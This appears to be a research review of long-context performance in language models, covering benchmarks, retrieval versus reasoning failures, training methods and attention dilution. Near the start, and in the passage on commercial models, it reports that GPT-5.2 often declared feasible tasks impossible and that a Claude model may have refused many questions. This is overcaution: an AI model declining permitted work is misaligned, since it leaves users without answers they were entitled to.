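Some models also scored badly because they gave no answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning in 64 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56 per cent of a sample of its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 because it often called the task impossible. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 per cent of the questions and got 52.8 per cent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent and got 44.5 per cent of those right. Overall, GPT-5.2 answered about 17 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-5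 about 37 per cent.

### Short problems in long inputs

A model can fail on a long input because it doesn't find the relevant text or because it finds the text but can't use it properly. Most benchmarks don't separate these two failures. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to make the relevant text so easy to find that any remaining drop in performance had to have another cause.

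The researchers started with problems that models solve well when the input is short. Three sets came from the standard benchmarks GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and HumanEval (programming exercises). The fourth, VarSum, lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three of them. The researchers split each problem into evidence, such as the list of values, and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end and filler in between. This kept the evidence in one piece, in a position where models usually find information easily.

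In a separate run, the models had to recite the evidence and question exactly. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B did this for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 points lower than without the filler. On VarSum, about 7,000 tokens of filler lowered Llama's accuracy by 59 points and Mistral 7B's by 44, while their rates of exact recitation fell by 8 and 2 points. Failed recitations could therefore account for only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

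The essays might still have distracted the models, so the researchers changed the filler in three further experiments with the same two models.

| Filler | Position of the evidence | Loss of accuracy with 30,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Blank spaces | Start of input | At least 7 points, and 48 for Llama on VarSum |
| Blank spaces | Next to the question | Up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral |
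| Masked, so the model cannot attend to it | Start of input | 8 to 50 points, depending on model and task |

In the most striking control, masking, the model attends to the same evidence and question as in the short version, and only the distance between them changes. Accuracy still fell on every task, with Llama's score on the programming exercises dropping from 57.3 to 7.3 per cent.

In one such failure, the model had to find x3 given that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, it wrote that x2 equals 100, but then wrote that it could not calculate x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

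These controls rule out failed retrieval and distracting content as complete explanations. They are weaker evidence about the effect of length alone, because each leaves another change in place. Moving the evidence next to the question restores the original distance between them, but the model can still attend to thousands of blanks. Masking prevents the model from attending to the blanks, but the evidence stays far from the question. Both models encode the relative positions of tokens, not their absolute positions, so combining the two controls would roughly recreate the short problem.

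The recitation test also measures a fairly easy kind of retrieval, because a model copying a passage only has to move from each word to the next. A model that passes the test could still fail at solving a problem, where it may have to go back for a particular value, such as x2, in the middle of its reasoning.

Larger commercial models lost less. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task and nothing on VarSum. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 to 9 points on school mathematics but lost up to 11 on programming. The exception was a Claude model whose multiple-choice score fell from 82.2 to 14.6 per cent. Guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. The drop may reflect refusals or a formatting problem more than weaker reasoning.

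### Reciting the evidence first

If a model can find the evidence but has trouble using it from far away, it can first copy the evidence into a short prompt. Du and colleagues asked the model to recite the relevant information, then gave it a new prompt with only the recited text and the question. The table shows Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems with essays as filler.

| Tokens of filler | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
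|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 70.6% | 49.3% | 43.4% | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| Recite, then answer | 76.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% |

At the longest length, reciting first raised accuracy by 31.2 points. It also raised accuracy by 5.6 points when there was no filler, so not all of the gain comes from shortening the input. GPT-4o had less to gain, and reciting first improved its scores by between 0 and 4 points on two of RULER's question-answering tasks, at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

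The method works only if the model can find the evidence, because anything it leaves out is missing from the second prompt. The researchers left the smaller models out of the RULER test for that reason. The evidence must also be short, but for a question about the most common category in a long list, the evidence is the whole list.

### Where long input clearly helps

For the same reason, supplying the whole document helps when a question depends on many parts of it. The second half of *Oolong* uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play *Dungeons & Dragons*. One example question is how many spells of a certain type the players cast. Episodes average 55,000 tokens, and the longest inputs join 24 episodes into 1.3 million tokens. The reference answers are reliable because fans of the show had already counted such events by hand.

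In one comparison, GPT-5 either read the whole transcript or worked as an agent that could search it by keyword and run code, for up to five steps. Reading everything scored 16 points higher with one episode and 18 points higher with two. The more facts a question needs, the more likely a search is to miss one. A search that finds each relevant line 90 per cent of the time will find all 20 lines needed for a counting question only 12 per cent of the time. The agent was simple, and a better search tool would narrow the gap.

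Code repositories pose the same problem when the answer depends on how the code has changed. In the LEAPS task with commits, the final form of the lines the model must write may not appear anywhere in the input. One commit may rename a function and a later one may change its arguments, so an extract with only the latest commit can leave out part of the answer. Accuracy falls as the history gets longer, but without the history the model would have to guess.

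Long contexts are already useful for large programming tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a benchmark in which the model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. Each attempt may use up to a million tokens of context. Over one to five attempts, Mythos 5 passed 84 to 93 per cent of the hidden tests. We can't tell from this result how much worse the model would do with a shorter context.

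More text can also help a model learn a pattern from observations. In another group of LEAPS tasks, the model reads a strong chess player's past games and predicts that player's next move in a new position, or reads many rounds of rock-paper-scissors and estimates what each player will do next. No single line contains the answer, but a longer record gives better evidence about a player, so an ideal predictor would keep improving. The models Yen and colleagues tested sometimes improved with some extra data at first, but got worse as the input grew. One model predicting market movements found a rule that fitted two of its examples, applied it to the question and ignored the rest of the record.

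Translation from a supplied grammar also gains from long input. If a language was almost absent from a model's training data, a grammar book and a word list in the prompt provide information the model cannot get from its weights. Translating one sentence may require a verb ending from one chapter, a word-order rule from another and several dictionary entries. Choosing the right pages in advance would require already knowing some of the grammar.

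By contrast, when only a few passages matter, a model can do worse reading everything than reading a selection. On LOFT, a benchmark where the answer lies in a large collection of documents, *UNREAL* found that giving the model a selection of passages beat giving it the full collection, whatever the size of the selection. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes a long-input task, which comes with a lot of material, from a long context, where the model receives all of it at once. A system can handle a long-input task through a series of short contexts.

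That approach can work even for counting, if the items are independent. *Trained Agentic Context Management* trained a 35-billion-parameter model to manage its own context and tested it on Oolong's lists of short texts. GPT-5.4 read each document in one call and began to lose accuracy at 40,000 tokens. The trained model did worse than GPT-5.4 on short documents but matched it on those above that length. The *Critical Role* transcripts are harder to divide because players return to earlier events and sometimes revise them.

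### Scores in late 2026

The length that counts as long has grown. By late 2026, *You don't need long context* put the threshold at about 256,000 tokens. Finding text at that length is no longer difficult for the best models. OpenAI's MRCR benchmark places several very similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the second poem about a given topic. On the version with eight similar items, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports these scores:

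| Model | 256K to 512K tokens | 512K to 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

Scores have improved a lot since 2025. Aigazine, a news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 per cent on MRCR with a million tokens, while earlier versions of Claude had scored around 18.5 per cent. These figures may come from a different version of the test, so they are only roughly comparable with those for OpenAI's models.

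GraphWalks separates finding text from combining it. The F1 scores below, from Anthropic's system card, penalise both missing and wrong nodes.

| Model | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M | Search, 256K | Search, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

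When the input grows from 256,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.5 loses about 30 points on both parent and search questions, which suggests that it was failing to find the links in the first place. Mythos 5 loses only 2.5 points on parent questions but 11.7 on search questions. It still finds a link in a million tokens almost every time, so its remaining difficulty is mostly in carrying out several steps in a row.

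AI Stats, a site that collects published results, lists GraphWalks search scores for 2025 models on inputs below 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3 per cent, GPT-5 scored 78.3, and by December GPT-5.2 had reached 94. Mythos 5 therefore does about as well with a million tokens as GPT-5 did with fewer than 128,000. If the required score is 75, effective context length grew roughly eightfold or more from GPT-5 to Mythos 5. If it is 90, GPT-5 fell short even below 128,000 tokens, and Mythos 5 reaches it at 256,000 but not at a million. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic corrected an ambiguity in the scoring and reworded the search question.

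It is harder to assess how the newest models handle long input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and two others on 14 benchmarks, none of which is a dedicated long-context test. OpenAI's MRCR scores above are for GPT-6 Astra, not for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The models that LEAPS tested at 512,000 tokens, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were all close to perfect on recall but remained weak at state tracking and pattern learning. They were often no better than simple guessing strategies at cup swapping, counting piles of coins and a simulated market, and they barely beat those strategies on several forecasting tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at retrieval, so it may also do better on these tasks.

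Open-weight models still lose accuracy at much shorter lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options. On LongBench, all three did worse beyond 16,000 tokens. Jev's accuracy was 93.5 per cent on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5 per cent on inputs of about 20,000. However, the longer inputs had different questions, which may have been harder. A second test kept the task the same and varied the input length and the position of the relevant sentence. All three models were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle of the input, an effect researchers have known about for years.

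Progress on these benchmarks also reflects general ability. A model that is better at planning a search through a graph will score higher on GraphWalks at any length, and a model with better recall of landmarks will score higher on NoLiMa. Oolong scores depend partly on how readily a model attempts tedious tasks and how well it budgets its reasoning. A single score at a million tokens therefore cannot show whether a model has become better at using long text or better at the underlying task. One way to isolate the effect of length is to give the same model the same questions with a short input and report the difference, as Du and colleagues did.

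Developers still avoid filling the context window when they can. When Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on a web research benchmark with a budget of 10 million tokens, the system compressed the context each time it reached 200,000 tokens, a fifth of what the model accepts. Summaries can lose details, such as why an earlier bug fix failed, so GPT-6 Astra can keep notes as it works in OpenAI's coding tool and search its earlier context windows.

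## How seldom training rewards the use of distant text

Many of these failures on long input could result from too little training in using distant text. A model learns to use distant text only when doing so lowers its training loss, which may happen too rarely in ordinary training. Researchers have tested this explanation by counting how often distant text lowers the loss, and by adding more examples where it does to see whether the model improves.

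### Long distances are rare

Most current models encode the distance between two tokens and not their absolute positions, so they learn to handle each distance from the token pairs in their training data. In a window of *L* tokens, a distance of *d* occurs *L* − *d* times. A window of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbours, 1,024 pairs that are 1,024 apart, and a single pair that is 2,047 apart. The share of pairs separated by more than a fraction *x* of the window is

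share(x) ≈ (1 − x)²

About a quarter of all pairs are therefore more than half a window apart, and 1 per cent are more than nine tenths of a window apart. These shares are the same for any window size.

Distant pairs of tokens are rarer in real data than in completely filled windows, because some documents are too short to contain them. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, measured the distances between tokens in SlimPajama, a widely used pretraining dataset, with a window of 2,048 tokens. Fewer than 20 per cent of pairs were at least 1,024 tokens apart and fewer than 5 per cent were at least 1,536 apart, compared with 25 and 6 per cent in completely filled windows.

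Even rare distances can occur many times in training. A trillion tokens in filled windows of 2,048 contain about 250 billion pairs of tokens that are 1,536 apart. To find out how much exposure a model needs, An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one with a window of 2,048 tokens and the other with 4,096, on a trillion tokens of SlimPajama each. After every 10 billion tokens, they hid four six-digit numbers in a text and lengthened it by 128 tokens at a time until the model could no longer find two of them. They took the longest text on which the model succeeded as its effective context length.

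The model with the longer window reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the one with the shorter window needed about a trillion. But the two curves nearly coincided when An and colleagues plotted effective length against how many times that distance had occurred in training. At an effective length of 1,280, each model had seen pairs of tokens 1,280 apart about 100 billion times. The longer window supplies such pairs faster because filled windows of 4,096 tokens contain 0.69 of them per training token, compared with 0.38 for filled windows of 2,048.

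The match is striking, but it comes from only two models. The longer window also exposed the model to longer distances and, by keeping more documents whole, gave it more practice at using distant text, so the two increased together.

### Making distant tokens appear closer

An and colleagues then changed how finished models encode distance, without any further training. Their method, STRING, leaves short distances alone and shortens long ones:

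d′ = d, if d < S

d′ = d − S + W, if d ≥ S

*S* is a third of the training window, and *W* is 128 tokens, which keeps the nearest tokens distinct from all the others. With a window of 131,072 tokens, *S* is about 43,700, so the model treats a token 120,000 positions back as if it were about 76,400 back. The model no longer uses the longest third of its distances, which training covered least. The drawback is that some tokens now share a distance. For example, tokens 10,000 and about 53,600 positions back appear equally far away.

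Scores still rose. The table gives results for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. InfiniteBench consists of retrieval, question-answering, summarisation, code and mathematics tasks.

| Model | Test | Original distances | Shifted distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Four needles | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RULER | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | RULER | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | RULER | 53.7 | 84.6 |
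| Llama 3.1 8B | InfiniteBench | 46.4 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | InfiniteBench | 45.3 | 56.9 |

The weights did not change, so these models could already retrieve the text when it appeared closer. Most of the benefit was in retrieval. Llama 3.1 70B's score for finding a key's value in a long list rose from 2.2 to 76.1, which accounts for 71 per cent of its average gain on InfiniteBench, while its question-answering score rose only from 13.7 to 16.7.

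Too little training on long distances would explain this result, but other methods that avoid those distances did not help as much. An and colleagues set ReRoPE, Self-Extend and DCA, three earlier methods that reuse shorter distances, to treat two thirds of the window as the model's full range. None of them raised Llama 3.1 8B's RULER score, so it matters how a method reassigns distances as well as which ones it avoids. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists three causes of underused context: undertrained positions, position encodings that weaken with distance, and growing competition among tokens for attention. If encodings weaken with distance, making text appear closer should help however much training the model has had.

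### Long sequences of short documents

Documents vary in length, so developers usually fill a training window by joining several of them, a practice called *packing*. They often add a mask that lets each token attend only to earlier tokens in its own document. With such a mask, if eight documents of 2,048 tokens fill a window of 16,384, no token can attend to more than 2,047 earlier tokens.

In *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured usable context in a training stream with 16,384-token windows. Tokens with less than about 4,000 tokens of usable context accounted for 72.6 per cent of the training loss. If every window had held one long document, such tokens would have made up a quarter of the total. The stream consisted largely of educational and mathematical web pages, and one with more books and code repositories would be less skewed toward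 short contexts.

Their method, EXACT, keeps the same stream but gives more weight to the loss on tokens with long usable context. It sorts tokens into groups by usable context, with each group covering twice the range of the one before. Groups below a threshold, which is about 4,000 tokens for the longest window, keep a weight of 1. Each group *b* above it gets

w_b = 1 + α · r_b / r̄, where r_b = q_b^(−γ)

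Here *q_b* is the group's share of the tokens above the threshold, and r̄ is the average of *r_b* over those tokens. With the chosen values, α = 0.15 and γ = 0.5, these tokens get 15 per cent more weight on average, and those in the rarest groups get the most. If three quarters of them had between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens of usable context and the rest had more, the two groups would get weights of 1.13 and 1.22. The share of the loss from tokens above the threshold rises only from 27.4 to 30.3 per cent.

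That small change improved all 28 averages that Zhu and colleagues compared. These covered seven models on NoLiMa and RULER, both within the training window and beyond it. The table shows the scores within the window, after both versions received the same instruction fine-tuning.

| Model | Window | NoLiMa, ordinary loss | NoLiMa, EXACT | RULER, ordinary loss | RULER, EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
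| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4K | 9.0 | 19.1 | 46.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8K | 16.9 | 19.2 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8K | 18.8 | 24.6 | 80.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16K | 26.4 | 27.3 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4K | 9.6 | 15.4 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8K | 30.1 | 40.7 | 58.0 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16K | 30.7 | 36.4 | 87.1 | 89.3 |

The gains range from 1 point to 18, with no clear relation to model size. Some of the differences could come from variation between training runs, which the reported confidence intervals do not cover because they were computed by resampling the test results.

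A comparison of weighting rules on Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence about the cause. Spreading the same extra weight over random tokens lowered the NoLiMa score by 0.4 points. Giving it to tokens late in the packed sequence, whatever their usable context, raised the score by 1.3 points. Increasing the weight uniformly for all tokens with long usable context raised it by 4.4 points, and using EXACT raised it by 5.7. Extra weight helped most when it went to tokens that had a long stretch of their own document before them.

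Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the model relied more on distant evidence. They tested it on fill-in-the-blank questions with and without the relevant evidence and measured how much the evidence strengthened its preference for the right answer. The effect was larger after EXACT than after ordinary training when the evidence was at least 4,000 tokens back, and about the same at short distances. They ran this test before instruction fine-tuning, so the benefit does not come only from a better answering style.

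### Long documents with weak long-range dependence

A model predicting a token late in a long document has plenty of usable context but may not need it. *Long Context is Not Long at All* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProLong, a method for choosing training documents whose distant parts help predict one another. ProLong cuts a 32,768-token document into 256 segments and scores pairs of segments on three measures.

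*Dependency strength* is the relative drop in the later segment's perplexity when a small language model can also see the earlier one:

strength = [PPL(later) − PPL(later | earlier)] / PPL(later)

*Dependency distance* is the number of segments between the two, divided by 255, the largest possible value. *Dependency specificity* is close to zero if all earlier segments help equally, as they do when a document repeats the same passage over and over. The score for a pair is

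(strength + distance) × specificity

Suppose a segment has a perplexity of 40 on its own and 30 when the model is also given a segment from 200 places earlier. The strength is 0.25 and the distance is 0.78. With a specificity of 0.5, the pair scores 0.52. A document's score is the sum of its pairs' scores, excluding pairs whose strength is too low. Scoring every pair would be slow, so the method samples 5,000 of the 32,640 pairs.

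The method adds the strength of a link to its distance, so a weak link between distant segments can outscore a strong link between closer ones. Even so, in a test set of 100 documents chosen for strong long-range dependence and 100 chosen for weak, 89 of the method's top 100 came from the strong group.

Chen and colleagues then extended the context window of Llama 2 models to 32,768 tokens by training on books and code files, each longer than the window. They compared training on the full set with training on a random half and on the half that ProLong scored highest.

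| Model and task | Full set | Random half | Selected half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, finding a value among 300 keys | 59.5 | 52.6 | 86.0 |
| 13B, finding a value among 300 keys | 84.1 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| 7B, questions over 20 documents | 43.9 | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| 13B, questions over 20 documents | 46.2 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| 7B, report summaries | 30.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| 13B, report summaries | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.5 |

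The selected half matched or beat the full set on every row, so the rejected documents contributed little to these scores. But only the smaller model's retrieval score improved greatly, and most other gains were a point or two.

In one illustration from ProLong, a storybook had about as little dependence between distant segments as a random string of short texts, while an academic paper had much more. This seems to conflict with *L²M*, which found that the first half of a book passage becomes more useful for predicting the second half as the passage gets longer. But ProLong measures dependence on one earlier segment of 128 tokens at a time, so it can miss information that builds up across many segments, such as a character's habits. One storybook is also weak evidence that fiction is poor training material, and Sun and colleagues had found that novels gained more from long context than textbooks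 did.

Later methods use attention instead of comparing perplexity. *LongAttn* (2025) scores a document by the share of attention that its tokens give to text beyond a set distance, measured in the first layer of a language model. *LADM* (2025) trains a compact model to measure attention between spans. Attention is a less direct sign of dependence than perplexity, because a model can attend to distant text without predicting the next token any better.

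### Weighting the tokens that need distant text

Even a well-chosen document consists mostly of tokens that nearby text predicts well. Fang and colleagues, who developed LongPPL to measure loss on key tokens, applied the same idea to training. Their loss, LongCE, multiplies the loss on each token by

weight = min( P(token | all earlier tokens) / P(token | recent tokens only), 5 )

If distant text raises a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.40, the token's weight is 4. A rise from 0.70 to 0.72 gives a weight of 1.03. Both probabilities come from the model being trained, so the method needs no separate evaluator. It adds about 80 per cent to the computation, or 36 per cent with settings that reduce the overhead.

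Fang and colleagues extended the context windows of several models to 32,000 tokens, once with the ordinary loss and once with LongCE. Each cell shows the two scores after 200 training steps, with the ordinary loss first.

| Model | Training text | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Books | 26.9 → 28.2 | 24 → 46 | 42.7 → 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, position interpolation | Books | 25.4 → 25.8 | 26 → 42 | 35.7 → 36.4 |
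| Llama 2 7B | Papers | 23.8 → 25.0 | 14 → 16 | 51.9 → 58.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Papers | 28.4 → 31.1 | 12 → 26 | 42.9 → 43.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | Papers | 28.2 → 28.9 | 14 → 18 | 52.3 → 62.5 |

Retrieval again improved most, and the gains on LongBench's more varied tasks were small. The LongEval scores are all even numbers, which suggests a test of about 50 questions, so a 2-point gain may come from one more correct answer.

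*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) compares several rules for weighting tokens. In one example, a sentence from *One Hundred Years of Solitude* names Melquíades, a character last mentioned 10,000 tokens earlier. A model with a 32,000-token context has a loss of 3.76 nats on the first token of the name, against 4.84 for a model with an 8,000-token context. The paper's rules base a token's weight on the absolute difference between the two losses, so a token that the long-context model predicts worse can also get a high weight, on the theory that the model can still learn it. LongCE instead lowers a token's weight when distant text makes the token less probable.

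The benefit was modest for Llama 3 8B, which Helm and colleagues extended from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Ordinary training already gave it 87.4 on RULER at the full length, and the best weighting raised this to 88.8. The version that scored highest on LongBench gained 2.1 points there but lost 3.2 on MMLU's short questions. Another version gained 0.7 points on LongBench without any loss on MMLU.

### Unused capacity for recall

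A model might also fail to recall distant text because its design cannot store enough of it. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, separated this possibility from too little training on recall. They studied *linear attention*, which compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size state. Models that use it often match full-attention models on average loss but do worse at recall.

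In one sample of educational web text, only 1.7 per cent of tokens clearly rewarded recall, meaning that they completed a rare two-token phrase that had already appeared in the same context. The earlier appearance was at least 512 tokens back in fewer than a fifth of these cases, or about 0.3 per cent of all tokens. On most other tokens, linear and full attention had nearly the same loss.

To measure how much a layer's state can hold, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to recall random pairs of symbols. With a state the same size as in one layer of their language models, the best design recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. But complete language models with about 340 million parameters used little of this capacity after ordinary training. In one test, a model read a passage of 2,048 tokens and then predicted each token of an exact copy. A model with full attention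 got 95.4 per cent of the tokens right, and one with a linear design called DeltaNet got 56 per cent. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did about as well as it would have without seeing the passage first, but after fine-tuning on copying it got 99.8 per cent right.

Ordinary training had therefore left the model performing far below what its memory allowed. But a model with full attention learned to copy from the same data, so the rarity of useful examples cannot be the whole explanation. The number of examples a model needs also depends on its design.

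Fine-tuning only on copying cut DeltaNet's next-token accuracy from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent when the passage was absent, an extreme case of the shift from parametric knowledge to reliance on context that Uzunoglu and colleagues describe. Lindqvist and Orvieto then tried two milder changes during the last fifth of training. One repeated some sentences later in the same context, which raised the share of tokens that reward recall from 1.7 to 2.9 per cent. The other was a version of LongCE that adds weight to a token only when distant text improves its prediction by more than 1 nat.

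Together, the changes raised scores for extracting facts from documents by 18.5 points on average across four linear designs, and question-answering scores by 5.2 points. They also raised perplexity on ordinary text by about 2, so a developer choosing by average loss would have picked the version without the changes, which had weaker recall.

The improvement did not always produce a complete answer. One design, trained with both changes from the start, predicted 98.1 per cent of answer tokens correctly in needle tests when given the correct preceding tokens, up from 91.9. When it had to write the whole answer itself, it succeeded 65.8 per cent of the time, up from 45.9. Loss weighting also gives no extra weight to a token if the model hasn't yet learned to use the distant clue that would help predict it, because the clue doesn't yet improve the prediction.

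### Training on tasks that need distant evidence

Reinforcement learning rewards whole answers instead of single tokens. The model writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. If the model can answer correctly only by using distant evidence, the reward depends directly on whether it does so.

A common version compares each answer's reward *r* with the others in its group:

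advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from the question. Researchers therefore look for questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time.

In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made ordinary questions harder by hiding them. Their KeyChain tasks contain many distracting documents and several chains of random identifiers, in which each identifier points to the next. The model must follow the right chain to find the question, then answer it using facts from several documents. Training on these tasks, along with easier questions and some mathematics, raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts by 23.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 21.1 points for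 the 14B model.

The models were trained on inputs of only about 16,000 tokens, but they also improved on inputs of up to 128,000. More exposure to long distances cannot explain this, because no two tokens in training were more than about 20,000 apart before the model began its answer. The models had learned to write a plan, retrieve facts for each step, and check them again when unsure. Copying a fact into the answer also puts it close to the reasoning that uses it, much as reciting the evidence did in Du and colleagues' experiments. The gain may therefore come more from working through the input better than from using distant tokens better in a single prediction.

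The training questions came from three public datasets that are also used in the standard tests of this skill, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the type of question. In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a wider mixture of 14,069 examples, with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. In some tasks, as in NoLiMa, the question and the evidence share no words. Others require the model to compare facts about many people, or to solve a mathematics problem whose numbers are scattered through a long document. The table gives average scores on seven long-context benchmarks.

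| Training data | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.4 | 49.9 | 61.8 |
| 1,591 questions about documents | 55.1 | 49.1 | 64.0 |
| About 15,000 KeyChain examples | 58.0 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
| Xu and colleagues' mixture | 60.6 | 53.1 | 68.2 |

KeyChain data added 2 to 5 points here, far less than in the original study. The tests were broader, and the Qwen3 models had already learned to reason at length before answering, so they had less to gain from a new way of working.

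The gains were largest on tests that resembled the training tasks. The 4B model gained 12.6 points on LongReason, and the mathematics training tasks were based on that test's method of spreading a problem through a long text. On GraphWalks, which had no close counterpart in the training mixture, the three models changed by +1.1, −1.3 and +1.8 points. Practice at finding and combining evidence evidently did little to improve step-by-step graph search. It did help with web research, where a model already trained as an agent gained 4.8 points on one benchmark and 7.0 on another.

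Researchers disagree about whether rewarding the final answer is enough. *LongR* (2026) cites evidence that this brings only limited gains on long input, and adds rewards for using relevant passages. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) also rewards the model for organising the evidence into a short summary before it reasons. Xu and colleagues scored only the final answers and attribute their results to varied data. The quality of the questions may matter as much as the reward, because a model can sometimes answer correctly from a single passage or from what it already knows. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) therefore discards any example in which one piece of evidence is nearly as useful as the full set.

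Reinforcement learning on long inputs takes a lot of compute because the model must write many answers to each one. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) avoids this by collecting worked reasoning on a short substitute for the input, then training the model to reproduce it from the full text. According to the paper, the developers of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already include synthetic or specially selected long-context data in training. Such models get more practice with distant text than those trained on packed web pages alone, so these methods may help them less.

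## How attention to relevant tokens weakens as input grows

Mohsin and colleagues also attribute underused context to growing competition among tokens for attention, so more training on distant text may not be enough. Because the weights of an attention head always add up to one, each added token takes some weight from the others.

### One attention step

An attention head first compares the current token's query vector *q* with the key vector *k* of each visible token *j*, which gives a score:

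s_j = q · k_j / √d

Here *d* is the number of entries in each vector. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into weights:

w_j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_i), summed over all visible tokens *i*

Each token also has a *value vector*, which holds the content the head can pass on. The head's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

output = Σ w_j v_j

Attention weights depend only on the differences between tokens' scores. A token whose score is 1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight, and one whose score is 8 higher gets nearly 3,000 times the weight. Every visible token gets a weight above zero.

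### Dilution in the simplest case

Suppose one relevant token outscores *n* − 1 others by Δ, and the others all have the same score. The relevant token's weight is then

w = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

To keep this weight at one half, the lead must be Δ = ln(n − 1).

| Visible tokens | Weight with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.9 |
| 8,000 | 0.27 | 9.0 |
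| 32,000 | 0.09 | 10.4 |
| 128,000 | 0.02 | 11.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 13.8 |

The required lead grows slowly, by about 0.7 each time the input length doubles. But a lead that a model learned on short inputs may not grow with the input.

This toy case assumes a single relevant token, equally irrelevant competitors, a fixed lead, and one head in one layer. None of these conditions has to hold in a trained model. With a lead of 20, the relevant token would keep 99.97 per cent of the weight among 128,000 tokens. Heads also specialise. According to *DySCO* (2026), the retrieval heads that copy text from the context make up less than 5 per cent of all heads, so thinly spread attention in most of the others may not matter. With several layers, an early layer can combine the content of a sentence into one token for a later layer to use. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect retrieval from up to a million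 tokens shows that the toy formula does not set a limit for real models.

### Falling attention in two search tasks

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this effect *score dilution* and prove a version that does not need equal scores. If at least *m* irrelevant tokens score no more than Δ below the relevant one, its weight is at most

1 / (1 + m · e^(−Δ))

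What matters is therefore the number of close competitors. A longer input dilutes attention severely only if it keeps adding them.

In two tests of Qwen3 models, the relevant line stayed the same while the text around it grew. The model had to find either a faulty entry in a log of bank transfers or a one-line bug in a code repository. Before answering, it either wrote out its reasoning or had some of its weights updated on the input. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy and the average share of attention on the relevant tokens across all layers and heads.

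| Task | Input tokens | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: attention | Updates: accuracy | Updates: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank log | 512 | 36.0% | 0.46 | 28.0% | 0.42 |
| Bank log | 2,536 | 6.0% | 0.22 | 14.4% | 0.41 |
| Bank log | 5,120 | 2.5% | 0.11 | 10.0% | 0.36 |
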